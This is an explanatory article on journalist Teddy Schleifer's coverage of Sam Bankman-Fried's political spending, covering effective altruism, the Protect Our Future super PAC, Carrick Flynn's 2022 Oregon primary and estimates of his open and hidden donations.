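# Teddy Schleifer's reporting on Sam Bankman-Fried's political spending and effective altruism

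## Schleifer, effective altruism and Bankman-Fried before the 2022 elections

Sam Bankman-Fried founded two cryptocurrency companies, the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX, and was one of the largest donors in American politics between 2020 and 2022. He explained his giving in terms of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Both companies went bankrupt in November 2022, and a month later federal prosecutors charged him with fraud and campaign-finance crimes. By then, the journalist Theodore Schleifer, who publishes as Teddy Schleifer, had covered him as a donor for more than a year and a half, first at the technology site Recode and then at Puck, a subscription outlet about wealth and power.

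### A reporter on the donor beat

Schleifer spent the summer of 2014 in the Washington bureau of The New York Times, then went to the Houston Chronicle, where he broke the news that Senator Ted Cruz would run for president in 2016. At CNN he covered Cruz's campaign and the big donors around it, and later led the network's digital coverage of money in politics. He then moved to San Francisco to work for Recode, which belonged to Vox, and built a beat covering the politics and philanthropy of technology billionaires such as Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Mark Zuckerberg. He joined Puck as a founding partner when it started in 2021. On 3 June 2024 he returned to the Times as a correspondent on its politics desk, to lead campaign-finance coverage up to that November's election.

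These details come from a staff memo by David Halbfinger, the paper's political editor, which Talking Biz News (2024) published. Halbfinger called Schleifer the world's foremost expert on Bankman-Fried's politics and philanthropy, a position Schleifer said he had reached somewhat by accident. Halbfinger was announcing Schleifer's hire, so he was not a neutral judge. More usefully, he wrote that for about a year after the indictment, Schleifer tried to publish something new about Bankman-Fried's influence operation every week.

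Schleifer describes his subject as inequality seen from the top. In *Billionaires Playing Politics*, a 2024 interview, he told the podcast host Niki Christoff that while other reporters write about poverty and the services poor people depend on, he writes about the tax accountants, wealth managers and family offices that serve the very rich. He pays close attention to the advisers donors employ, because a billionaire who hires full-time political staff will probably spend more than $10 million in an election cycle. He also warned against overestimating how carefully donors plan. Some see a senator's advertisement and decide to send a million dollars, and he is struck by how little process goes into many gifts.

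Two of Schleifer's opinions bear on how he saw Bankman-Fried. In The Almanac's *Meet the man hunting down how Silicon Valley’s billionaires are spending every dollar* (2022), he said that most technology donors care more about education, immigration and the climate than about getting favourable technology policy. In his account, they become rich young and like to start their own foundations around a favourite problem. A reporter who believes this will be less suspicious of a crypto billionaire's interest in pandemics than one who expects every donor to be buying regulation. His second opinion, a criticism of his own coverage, was that billionaires had somewhat less power than people supposed, and the merely rich, the top one per cent, somewhat more.

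### Effective altruism and the rules on political money

Effective altruists compare how much good a dollar or an hour would do in different causes, regardless of the giver's personal attachments. This reasoning leads to the idea of earning to give. If a banker's salary can pay for several charity workers, an able graduate may do more good by taking the highly paid job and donating much of the income. Bankman-Fried followed this approach when he joined the trading firm Jane Street after studying physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, intending to fund effective charities. In 2016 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give away at least a tenth of one's income. He worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, before he founded Alameda.

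Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, above all from catastrophes that could end it, is a leading moral priority. Its adherents reason that the people who may live in future centuries vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small cut in extinction risk could matter more than large benefits today. Engineered pandemics and advanced AI are therefore among their main concerns. By 2022 Bankman-Fried planned to give most of his wealth to effective altruist and longtermist causes, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Sam Bankman-Fried*, he spoke of $100 million in that year alone for the risks from AI and pandemics.

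American law gives a donor with such sums several routes into politics. A person may give a candidate's own campaign only a few thousand dollars per election. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, the very rich have instead spent heavily through outside groups, a history that the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces. Three terms from this area recur in Schleifer's reporting:

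- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.
- A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. It need not name its donors publicly, which is why reporters call such spending dark money.
- A straw donor makes a political donation in their own name with someone else's money, which is illegal in federal elections. Two of Bankman-Fried's associates, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, later pleaded guilty over their roles as straw donors, as LPE Project's *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* recounts.

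Only some of these routes are publicly disclosed, so any ranking of donors covers only disclosed gifts. Fortune (2024) made the same distinction in an article on crypto money, reporting that super PACs, unlike other groups, do not hide their donors.

### The 2020 gifts and the Recode interview

Bankman-Fried made his first political donation less than two months before the 2020 presidential election, giving $350,000 to Vote Tripling PAC, a group that encouraged people to bring friends to the polls. Over the following eight weeks he gave $5.6 million, according to Jewish Insider's *The young crypto billionaire who wants to change political fundraising* (2021). That put him among the 50 largest disclosed donors of the cycle on a list by OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. Of that total, $5 million went to Future Forward USA, a super PAC linked to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder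 and one of effective altruism's biggest funders. Future Forward bought more than $100 million of advertising for Joe Biden in the last days of the race.

Wiblin made the gifts sound larger when he introduced Bankman-Fried on the 80,000 Hours podcast as the second-largest public donor to Biden's election campaign. The two rankings can both be right, since one covers donors to either party and the other only Biden's supporters. But "campaign" is imprecise, because most of the money went to a super PAC, which is legally separate from the campaign and takes no instructions from it.

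Hardly anyone in politics knew who Bankman-Fried was. New York magazine ran a profile of him, *127 Minutes With… Sam Bankman-Fried* (Wallace, 2021), under the question of who the mysterious Biden donor was, and Schleifer's interview followed in March. Schleifer was therefore early to cover Bankman-Fried, though not the first, and he approached him as a donor. The interview was published as *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden’s biggest donors*, with a line beneath the headline about a man who "uses math for … everything".

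Recode's *This 28-year-old billionaire wants to give away all his money*, an audio summary of the interview, put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $10 billion and described his plan as making a tremendous amount of money by any means necessary, then giving it all away. The phrase "by any means necessary" is Recode's paraphrase and predates his fraud conviction. Recode also noted that his rank among Silicon Valley's biggest contributors to pro-Biden groups was based only on disclosed giving. His fortune was largely the estimated worth of his own companies and their digital tokens, and estimates changed quickly. Jewish Insider put it just short of $9 billion in July 2021. A month later, he put it at $15 billion in an interview for Inside Philanthropy's *A Young Crypto-Billionaire’s Nascent Approach to Giving* (2021).

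Bankman-Fried told Schleifer that he wanted to find out how he could do the most good. He said politics had always been on his list of things to examine, though he had been fairly sceptical of it. He had in mind the comparison that effective altruists make for any uncertain gift, which is based on expected value. For a political donation, that is the change it makes in the chance of the better result, multiplied by how much better that result would be. To use invented figures, a $5 million gift that raises a candidate's chance of winning by one in ten thousand breaks even if the victory is worth $50 billion to the world, less than one per cent of annual federal spending. By this arithmetic, a gift with a tiny effect on a presidential race can do more good than one with a certain benefit elsewhere.

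Jewish Insider's reporting on Bankman-Fried touched on both factors in the product, how much a donation changes the odds of winning and how much better one outcome is than the other. He had been involved with Mind the Gap, a donor network run by his mother, the Stanford law professor Barbara Fried, which tried to estimate how much each dollar improved the Democrats' chances of winning the House or the presidency. He had also told New York magazine that he might sit out 2024 altogether, depending on who ran. If a candidate faced a near-identical twin, he said, "may the best twin win". A donation in such a race would not be worth making, however many votes it moved, because the two outcomes would be equally good.

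He thought other billionaires gave too little by this standard. He considered $100 million a rounding error for someone with $50 billion in cash, and he faulted anyone that rich who could find no use for it at a big moment. He was also willing to gamble. Someone who spends money on himself gets less from the second million than from the first, so he has reason to play safe. A donor facing problems far larger than his fortune has less reason for caution, because his last million may do nearly as much good as his first. In their 2022 interview, Wiblin and Harris drew out this case for choices whose possible gains outweigh a substantial chance of failure.

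The weak point in applying this method to elections is the first number, because an election happens only once and nobody can observe afterwards whether a gift moved the odds by one in ten thousand or not at all. A donor can be badly wrong for years without finding out. The method also doesn't specify whose estimate of "better" to use, and a donor with business before the government has a reason to bias that estimate. Bankman-Fried told Schleifer in the same interview that he could be most useful to Biden as an expert on crypto regulation.

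Schleifer did raise objections with Bankman-Fried. According to one reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he asked about the strange maximalism of earning to give compared with ordinary corporate responsibility schemes. He also raised the criticism that effective altruists give too little consideration to race when choosing what to fund.

### "The Notorious S.B.F."

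In mid-2021 Bankman-Fried still looked like an occasional donor. Jewish Insider found no political contributions from him since the previous October and reported that he did not intend to make politics a long-term cause, although he was already funding Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by his brother Gabe. The press mostly wrote about his character. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the conscience of a crypto billionaire* (Zillman, 2021) described a man who admitted he was in business for the money but insisted he did not want it for himself.

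Schleifer's account in Puck the next winter, *The notorious S.B.F* (Schleifer, 16 February 2022), had a different emphasis. According to its one-sentence abstract in the researcher Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, the article presented the 29-year-old "crypto zillionaire" as the epitome of a new generation of mega-donors entering big-money politics. Schleifer was treating Bankman-Fried as a lasting political force nine months before FTX failed, and before the super PAC Protect Our Future had made his name familiar in Democratic primaries. After the collapse, in Puck's *The Bankman-Fried Mystique*, Schleifer suggested that the political spending had reached as much as $100 million over three years.

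In a 2024 conversation with Christoff, Schleifer distinguished Bankman-Fried from similar donors. He placed Moskovitz at the head of a younger group of technology billionaires who give to Democrats because they hope to prevent the end of the world, and who do not much enjoy politics for its own sake. Bankman-Fried shared those beliefs, Schleifer said, but he also "did love the game and loved schemes", and he was pushing for crypto policies that would help his business. Schleifer said all of this was true at once. He was speaking after the criminal case, but the 2021 interview already contained both the altruist's calculation and the offer of advice on crypto rules.

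### "EA-sympathetic", but for transparency first

Soon after Puck launched, Schleifer introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called himself "EA-sympathetic" and said he was trying to report on the forum's question of how people with resources can do the most good. He said he mainly wanted to give the public new information about a philanthropic sector that was less transparent than many people would like. He was particularly interested in the "collision between EA and Democratic politics," and listed Bankman-Fried's pandemic work and Moskovitz's political activities among his recent subjects.

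The post was openly a pitch for subscribers, and its readers were people he would want as sources, so his professed sympathy is somewhat less reliable as evidence of his views. His commitment to disclosure is better supported, because he described it in much the same way to general audiences. He told The Almanac that he regarded billionaire influence as a fact, without meaning that as a criticism, and that his job was to unearth information, whatever arguments it ended up supporting. When a forum commenter quoted an interview in which he said he was neither a critic nor a defender of the system, he replied, posting as teddyschleifer, that his primary "ideology" was being "pro-transparency above all else".

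The replies were mixed. The same commenter thought the Recode interview was "quite fair" and portrayed Bankman-Fried in a neutral-to-positive way, as perhaps a bit quirky. They thought the more recent coverage was fair too. Another welcomed Schleifer because effective altruism needed better outside scrutiny. This commenter found much existing criticism silly or unhelpful, and thought a writer who took the ideas seriously while questioning the big players would be valuable. A third warned that anything people wrote to Schleifer could end up in an article, advised them to read his work before engaging, and worried that the post made him sound closer to the movement than he was. Someone else objected that the title described Puck as focused on philanthropy, and Schleifer conceded that he should have written "in part".

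Schleifer returned to the forum in November 2022, as FTX was failing. In a post titled *New story on SBF, the future of his philanthropy, politics*, he again called himself sympathetic and offered anonymity or off-the-record conversations to anyone willing to talk. One commenter reminded members that the Centre for Effective Altruism had advice on dealing with journalists. Another accepted the reminder but called Schleifer a good journalist whose latest story was balanced and accurate.

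That same month Schleifer published a list of media organisations that had received money from Bankman-Fried. The libertarian magazine Reason reproduced the list, which included Vox, Schleifer's former employer and the publisher of the 2021 interview. Schleifer gave no dates for the grants, so it is unclear from the list whether Vox had any financial tie to Bankman-Fried when the interview ran.

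## The pandemic lobbying campaign and the Oregon primary

Schleifer's main story about Bankman-Fried's pandemic politics, *Inside S.B.F.'s $12 Million Long Shot*, appeared in Puck in May 2022. Bankman-Fried had spent about $12 million trying to elect Carrick Flynn, an unknown Democrat he had never met, to the House of Representatives from Oregon, and Flynn had just lost his primary. In the long excerpt that Election Law Blog reprinted, Schleifer presented the race as a fallback after a lobbying campaign in Congress had failed.

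### Thirty billion dollars from Congress

Guarding Against Pandemics, the group that Gabe Bankman-Fried ran with his brother's money, was founded in 2020. Its main goal became supporting a Biden administration proposal for $30 billion to contain future pandemics. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, says the founders created the group for that purpose, but it cannot have been the original one because Biden did not take office until January 2021. According to The American Prospect, Gabe wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak. For COVID-19, that would have meant a vaccine by May 2020.

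The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year, which is the most the country could sensibly spend on prevention even if the spending worked perfectly. The White House's plan, published in September 2021, would have cost $65 billion over ten years, or $6.5 billion a year. On these figures, it would have paid for itself by cutting expected losses by about four per cent.

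That same month, a House committee put $15 billion for pandemic preparedness into the Build Back Better Act, Biden's large social-spending bill. Gabe Bankman-Fried (2021), in *How Congress Can Prevent the Next Pandemic*, welcomed this as a first step but pointed out that it was less than half a per cent of the package. The brothers wanted $30 billion, and Schleifer wrote that the bill didn't include anything close to that. Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the party needed, then blocked the whole bill.

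After regrouping, the brothers and their advisers backed a pandemic-prevention ballot measure in California and set out to elect a few members of Congress who would put pandemics ahead of every other issue. For the elections, Bankman-Fried started the super PAC Protect Our Future and gave it $9 million in February 2022 and $4 million in March.

He told Schleifer on the night before the Oregon vote that preparedness had no organised opponents and that legislators were not deliberately choosing to risk another outbreak. "Instead, the default for everything is inaction," he said. Gabe made the same complaint about Congress to Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), saying, "Everyone is supportive but few people champion it." If the obstacle is inaction, a single member willing to call in favours and devote staff time to preparedness might get it funded, whereas one more friendly vote in a House of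 435 would hardly matter against opposition.

The diagnosis fits the lack of a hostile lobby better than it fits what happened to the bill. Pandemic money had to compete with everything else in the package, and it was lost when Manchin refused to vote for the package. A new member from Oregon could not have changed that. New members also have little control over what Congress takes up, as Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser who had lobbied at several levels of government, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum after the election. In her experience, time spent with committee chairs was quite effective because they control so much of the agenda.

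### How Protect Our Future chose candidates

The brothers divided the work because of campaign-finance law. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* describes how Guarding Against Pandemics vetted and endorsed candidates from both parties. Protect Our Future considered those endorsements when deciding where money would most improve a candidate's chances. Its president, Michael Sadowsky, had worked as a strategist for Guarding Against Pandemics. Schleifer counted 20 endorsed candidates in May.

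FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* gives the fullest account of the PAC's finances. The PAC raised $28 million by 30 June, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. By 21 July it had spent $21.3 million, all of it in Democratic House primaries, and only two outside groups in the country had spent more. Wall Street On Parade's *Crypto Billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried Is Dangling $1 Billion in Political Donations* (2022) found that his $23 million came in three cheques between 4 February and 14 April. Since Schleifer counted $13 million by the end of March, the April cheque was presumably for about $10 million. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, credited him with $27 million by June in *FTX funneled $27 million to these Democrat candidates before it imploded*. The sources apparently disagree about who supplied the last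 $4 million.

About half of the spending went to Flynn. By late April the PAC had also spent nearly $2 million supporting Lucy McBath, a congresswoman from Georgia, and nearly $1 million supporting Jasmine Crockett, a Texas state representative. It later backed Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. McBath, Garcia and Foushee won their primaries.

### Carrick Flynn

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, then went to Yale Law School. He worked abroad for five years on legal and human rights issues, and later did research at Oxford and Georgetown. He moved back to Oregon in 2020. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?*, traced his links to his backers through effective altruism. Flynn's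 wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism when Bankman-Fried was briefly employed there, though on different continents. Flynn said he had never talked to Bankman-Fried and didn't think his wife had either.

A more important connection was Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Flynn's former boss at Oxford, who by 2022 led pandemic grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz helped fund. In February, writing in a personal capacity, he told effective altruists in *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (Snyder-Beattie, 2022) that Flynn was the first person to run for Congress on a platform of preventing pandemics. He argued that they should give if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million of donations. Bankman-Fried used the same expected-value method for presidential races. The threshold implies that the legal maximum of $5,800 would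 raise Flynn's chance of winning by about one in 8,600, or two percentage points per million dollars at a constant rate.

Flynn had studied pandemics since 2015 and had helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal. He had also lobbied for the pandemic measures in the failed bill. In Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022), his campaign manager, Avital Balwit, said he was running to prevent another pandemic. His website, however, listed pandemic prevention below jobs, health care and bipartisanship, and the super PAC's advertisements presented him as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs.

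AI risk hardly figured in the race. Flynn had spent years on the subject at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group he co-founded, and had written about superintelligence with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. VanderHart reported this work because it helps explain how Flynn knew his early supporters. But Daniel_Eth (2022), an effective altruist who had donated to Flynn, observed in the post-mortem *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* that Flynn's opponents never used this work against him. They attacked the crypto money, his inexperience, his recent return to the state and his record of voting in only two of the previous 30 elections. Bankman-Fried didn't mention AI either when he explained the race to Schleifer, at least in the excerpt, where the only cause he mentions is pandemics.

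### The outside money and the result

Eight other Democrats were running in the new district, which stretched from Portland's south-western suburbs past Salem. They included the state representatives Andrea Salinas and Teresa Alonso Leon and the former county commissioner Loretta Smith, all women of colour. In March another candidate, the Intel engineer Matt West, filed an election complaint alleging that the timing of Protect Our Future's advertisements showed that Flynn had given the PAC special access to campaign footage, which would have breached the ban on coordination. Flynn's campaign denied it.

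Flynn's rivals objected much more strongly after learning on 11 April that House Majority PAC was buying about $1 million of advertising for him. This super PAC, which is close to the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, exists to help Democrats beat Republicans and does not usually take sides in primaries. OPB's *National Democrats choose favorite via PAC Oregon 6th Congressional District primary* (2022) reported a joint statement in which six of Flynn's opponents, including Salinas, called the decision "unprecedented and inappropriate". Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". The head of BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, complained that national Democrats were propping up Salinas's opponent, and his group began spending in support of Salinas ten days later.

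House Majority PAC normally stays out of primaries. It suggested that Flynn, a newcomer, was the strongest candidate for November, but never explained why. His rivals suspected that it had backed him in exchange for Bankman-Fried's money. Later filings made this more plausible, though they did not prove a bargain. They showed that Bankman-Fried, Flynn's main supporter, had given the group $6 million on 4 April, a week before the news broke. The donation was six times what the group then spent on Flynn.

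In the final weeks Protect Our Future attacked Salinas, the only time it spent money against a Democrat. One advertisement called her a drug company lobbyist. Lukas Finnveden, a forum member who checked its citations, found that they referred to a year she spent with a chemical manufacturers' association in the 1990s and to her lobbying for public employee unions. The closest support he could find for the claim was that one of her 11 lobbying clients in 2014 was Express Scripts, a pharmacy benefits company that later gave her campaign $250. He concluded that the advertisement was "very misleading".

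MacKenzie's *Crypto Corruption* reported that a group called Justice Unites Us, which described itself as mobilising Asian American voters, also spent $846,000 on Flynn. Greenough later checked the filings and found that all the group's money had come from Protect Our Future, in transfers made too late to be disclosed before the vote.

| Outside group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | Supporting Flynn | $10.45 million |
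| Protect Our Future | Opposing Salinas | $0.94 million |
| Justice Unites Us | Canvassing for Flynn | $0.85 million |
| House Majority PAC | Supporting Flynn | about $1 million |

These amounts explain most of the differences between the totals reported in the press. FactCheck.org's $10.5 million covers only Protect Our Future's direct support for Flynn. Adding its attacks on Salinas gives $11.4 million, and adding Justice Unites Us gives $12.2 million. Schleifer's "about $12 million" fits either figure. In November he put Flynn's share at half of $27 million, or $13.5 million. That is too high, since even $12.2 million is only 45 per cent of the total. Half was about right in July, when the PAC had spent less elsewhere.

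Salinas won the primary easily. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported her leading Flynn by 41 per cent to 19 in early returns, and Flynn conceded that night and offered to knock on doors for her. Her final vote was about twice his, and she won the seat in November.

A few days after the election, while officials were still counting ballots, Greenough put the cost of Flynn's support at $1,200 a vote. Flynn finished with roughly 13,000 votes. Outside groups spent $12.3 million supporting him, which comes to about $950 a vote, or just over $1,000 if spending on attacks against Salinas is included.

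### Did the money backfire?

The day after the primary, Schleifer commented on Daniel_Eth's forum post as teddyschleifer. He said he thought the super PAC's donations had backfired "to some extent" because local coverage of Flynn was mostly about the money he was getting from a crypto billionaire in the Bahamas. He did not think Flynn would have been better off without the donations, but he wondered how the race would have gone if Protect Our Future had spent only about $2 million.

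There is good evidence that voters noticed and disliked the spending. According to a forum member who had volunteered for Flynn, a poll found that 26 per cent of voters had an unfavourable opinion of him, against seven per cent for Salinas. Greenough, who had helped to run a candidates' forum, often saw three Flynn advertisements in an hour of television, but she said he remained an enigma to voters. Another person who had grown up in the district said that Flynn never clearly defined himself, so voters defined him by his apparent crypto backing.

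Polling also suggests that the last weeks of advertising did little. In early May Salinas led Flynn by 18 per cent to 14, with most voters undecided. By the primary she had gained around 20 points and he four or five. One poll with a four-point margin of error can't support a precise estimate, but Flynn clearly did badly among voters who decided late, after months of his advertisements.

The objection to Schleifer's theory is that hardly anyone had heard of Flynn before the money arrived, yet he came second of nine. Daniel_Eth doubted that voters react much more strongly to $10 million than to $2 million, since both are very large numbers. He pointed out that other candidates with $1 million or $2 million from Bankman-Fried had faced the same crypto accusations and mostly done well. But they had more political experience than Flynn, so their victories don't show what a smaller sum would have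 done for him. The scale may also have mattered in another way, as someone replying to Daniel_Eth argued. It made the primary the most expensive in the country, which attracted national reporters and perhaps helped rally support behind a rival.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought Flynn had been unlucky because Salinas was the one Hispanic Democrat with a realistic chance of adding to the party's Hispanic members that year, which gave BOLD PAC a special reason to help her. Another commenter replied that BOLD PAC first spent on 21 April, after House Majority PAC had entered the race. On that timeline, its spending looks like a response to the intervention for Flynn. If Bankman-Fried's $6 million gift brought House Majority PAC in, that gift may have done the most damage, though it appears in none of the totals for the race.

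Schleifer's suggestion is therefore plausible, though one election is not enough to settle it. The first million or two probably won Flynn votes, because few people would have known his name otherwise. The case that the other $10 million helped him is much weaker. Bankman-Fried had said on a podcast that people who want to do good should limit how much they worry about publicity, but in Oregon the publicity affected whether the spending worked.

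Some effective altruists still defended the spending. Nathan Young estimated on the forum that $13 million had raised Flynn's chance of winning the primary from five per cent to 30 per cent, and gave him an 80 per cent chance of winning in November if he became the nominee. Those assumptions imply a cost of about $65 million per expected seat. But the 30 per cent came from a forecasting site, and Ryan Carey thought that, in hindsight, ten per cent was closer. With Young's other assumptions unchanged, that raises the cost to $325 million per expected seat.

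### Pandemics or crypto?

Others besides Flynn's rivals suspected that the real cause was cryptocurrency. Congress was considering which agency should regulate the industry, and Bankman-Fried favoured a bill that would give the job to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller regulator than the Securities and Exchange Commission. In The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress*, Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, said Bankman-Fried appeared to be cultivating allies who might support such a proposal. Critics pointed to beneficiaries like Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman who publicly promoted crypto. After the collapse, an opinion column in The Washington Times (2022) described the PAC as a way for Bankman-Fried to buy an aura of virtue among Democrats.

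Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the PAC, told The Intercept that the brothers supported Torres because he had pushed for prototype vaccines, protective equipment and rapid tests. He said the aim was to support champions of pandemic prevention and to show other politicians that backing the cause would bring them allies in future campaigns. The Intercept later received $500,000 from Bankman-Fried's foundation for pandemic coverage, which it disclosed in an editor's note.

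The Flynn race is the best evidence for the PAC's account. About half the PAC's money went to a man who had worked on pandemics for years and had no known interest in crypto. Anyone trying to buy votes on financial regulation could have found safer candidates for far less. Bankman-Fried also supported crypto-friendly politicians separately and openly, through a $2 million donation to an industry PAC created for that purpose.

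The rest of the spending is harder to interpret. Many of the other beneficiaries were likely winners, and some were friendly to crypto, but that friendliness proves little without knowing how many similar Democrats held the same views and got nothing. The PAC also had no plans to spend in the general election, although Democratic control of Congress would have affected the chances of any large pandemic bill. That choice is as consistent with a search for grateful members in safe seats as with a search for individual champions. The strategy Levine described, in which politicians learn that helping the cause brings campaign support, would make a donor influential whatever his motives were.

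Schleifer discussed Bankman-Fried's politics in July 2022 on Newcomer's podcast *SBF Plays Crypto Savior*. He sorted them into two "buckets", ordinary corporate lobbying for crypto and personal giving based on effective altruism, and acknowledged that critics didn't believe the second was separate. He was happy for listeners to be as cynical as they liked about the lobbying, but he treated the altruism as sincere. Still, he doubted that the people receiving the money could keep the two apart, since a politician who wanted to stay on Bankman-Fried's good side could support either pandemic prevention or light regulation of crypto.

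## What Bankman-Fried spent, openly and in secret

Bankman-Fried spent about $12 million on the Flynn race. In November 2022, after FTX went bankrupt, Schleifer told his colleague Jon Kelly in Puck that Bankman-Fried had spent up to $100 million in total on politics over three years, an estimate based on "some reporting and informed speculation".

### Adding up the $100 million

Schleifer listed four amounts. Bankman-Fried had made about $40 million in disclosed contributions in the 2022 cycle, including $27 million to Protect Our Future. In 2020, he and his hedge fund, Alameda, had given $10 million to Future Forward, a Democratic super PAC. He gave half of that in his own name, so the rest presumably came from Alameda. He had also spent $12 million on a California ballot measure. Guarding Against Pandemics took in about $22 million in 2021, most of it probably from him.

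If all of that $22 million was Bankman-Fried's, the four amounts total $84 million. Schleifer could add up only "north of $80 million." The other $16 million or so was his allowance for gifts he couldn't identify.

Even $84 million may be too high, because the California money passed through Guarding Against Pandemics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that Alameda gave the group just over $12 million between December 2021 and March 2022, and that the group passed it on to the committee behind the measure. Ballotpedia (2022), which tracks elections, listed Guarding Against Pandemics as the committee's largest donor, at $12 million. Whatever arrived in December was part of the group's 2021 revenue, so Schleifer counted it twice. If nearly all of it arrived that month, his items add up to about $72 million.

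But Schleifer's list left out whatever the group received in 2022. FTX's new managers later sued to recover money, alleging that Bankman-Fried had directed at least $35 million to the group, mostly from Alameda accounts that held customers' funds (Fortune, 2023). That figure should already include the California money. The list also omitted a secret $10 million gift to One Nation, a Republican nonprofit, which Schleifer reported separately.

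| Item | Schleifer's list | With later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed gifts, 2022 cycle | about $40 million | about $40 million |
| Democratic super PAC, 2020 | $10 million | $10 million |
| California measure | $12 million | included in the next line |
| Guarding Against Pandemics | up to $22 million (2021 only) | at least $35 million |
| One Nation | not listed | $10 million |
| Total | up to $84 million | about $95 million |

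So Schleifer's estimate was about right, although the items he listed for it added up to less. Two other totals don't confirm it, because they cover the companies' donations and he was estimating what Bankman-Fried had spent himself. In January 2023, FTX's bankruptcy lawyers counted $93 million in political donations. Prosecutors cited an internal Alameda spreadsheet that recorded more than $100 million.

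Every count of his political spending may still leave out some of the money. Mind the Gap, his mother's donor network, had 2,200 donors and had directed hundreds of millions of dollars to Democratic candidates and voter-turnout groups. Schleifer, who had revealed the network in 2020, did not know how much of that money came from Bankman-Fried.

Schleifer used the estimate to argue that the press was focusing on the wrong spending. Reporters were asking members of Congress whether they would give away the $2,900 cheques from Bankman-Fried, which he called "basically a pittance". He also accused Republicans of exaggeration and rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had been Biden's second-biggest donor in 2020 as a right-wing talking point, although Wiblin, a sympathetic interviewer, had said much the same.

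### Plans for 2024

Schleifer thought Democrats cared about Bankman-Fried mainly because of what he might give in a few years. He said many had tried to get money from Bankman-Fried, but he had heard of relatively few who succeeded.

Schleifer described those plans in a Puck story on 23 November 2022. DeMastri (2022) summarised the story in *Disgraced Crypto Ex-CEO Was Plotting to Spend Nearly $1 Billion Boosting Dems* for the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service. According to the summary, Bankman-Fried had filed papers in Delaware in April 2022 to create an umbrella organisation called the Center for the Future. It would work on issues from pandemic preparedness to democracy reform, as the start of a 50-year campaign to change American politics. Someone who had worked with the organisation told Schleifer that Bankman-Fried saw the world's biggest problems as "multi-decade,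 multi-century trillion-dollar problems", too large to solve in one career.

Bankman-Fried had also bought Deck, a start-up that helped Democrats decide which voters to target, for roughly $5 million. His mother had recommended it. His staff were running experiments on Facebook advertisements, community newsletters and other campaign tools to find out which worked. These experiments could have given him a more reliable estimate of how many votes each dollar would change.

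The story's most quoted claim was that Bankman-Fried might have spent as much as $1 billion in the 2024 cycle, about 25 times his disclosed giving for 2022, which would have made him the Democrats' biggest donor. This was only a possibility, and it depended on a fortune that turned out not to exist, but DeMastri's headline presented it as a plot. The parts of the story that rest on documents are more modest. Schleifer found the Center for the Future in a corporate database and took Guarding Against Pandemics' 2021 revenue of $22.7 million from its tax filing.

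### The Republican money

While Bankman-Fried was known as a Democratic donor, another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, was financing Republicans. Salame, who ran FTX's digital markets division, founded a super PAC called American Dream Federal Action. Schleifer told Kelly that Salame had spent $24 million "of his own money" to back Republican candidates, and that some of Bankman-Fried's personal political advisers had advised Salame on how best to give it. Salame also supported his girlfriend, the crypto executive Michelle Bond, in her Republican run for Congress on Long Island.

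Schleifer was right that FTX money had gone to both parties, but wrong to call it Salame's own. Daily Kos' *FTX and the Dems got his money* (2023), a post on a Democratic blog, relayed evidence from Bankman-Fried's trial that Salame had used Alameda's funds to make millions of dollars in donations to Republicans. Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors also brought campaign-finance charges against Bond in August 2024.

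In his first interview after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried said he had given as much to Republicans as to Democrats, and that "All my Republican donations were dark." Moore, a reporter for the investigative site Sludge, noted that Bankman-Fried also thought he might have been the second- or third-biggest Republican donor of the midterms.

Schleifer found the claim of equal giving "very hard to believe". Political Wire's *Sam Bankman-Fried's McConnell Money Tickle* (2022) quoted a passage from his reply, in which he wrote that people close to Bankman-Fried also doubted it and that one of his advisers had called it flatly untrue. Schleifer thought Bankman-Fried was probably exaggerating, as he often did. But he also reported that shortly before the midterms, Bankman-Fried's aides had begun moving large sums to groups allied with the Republican leadership, some of them through channels that hid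 the donor. Puck summed up Schleifer's explanation as "power and relevance".

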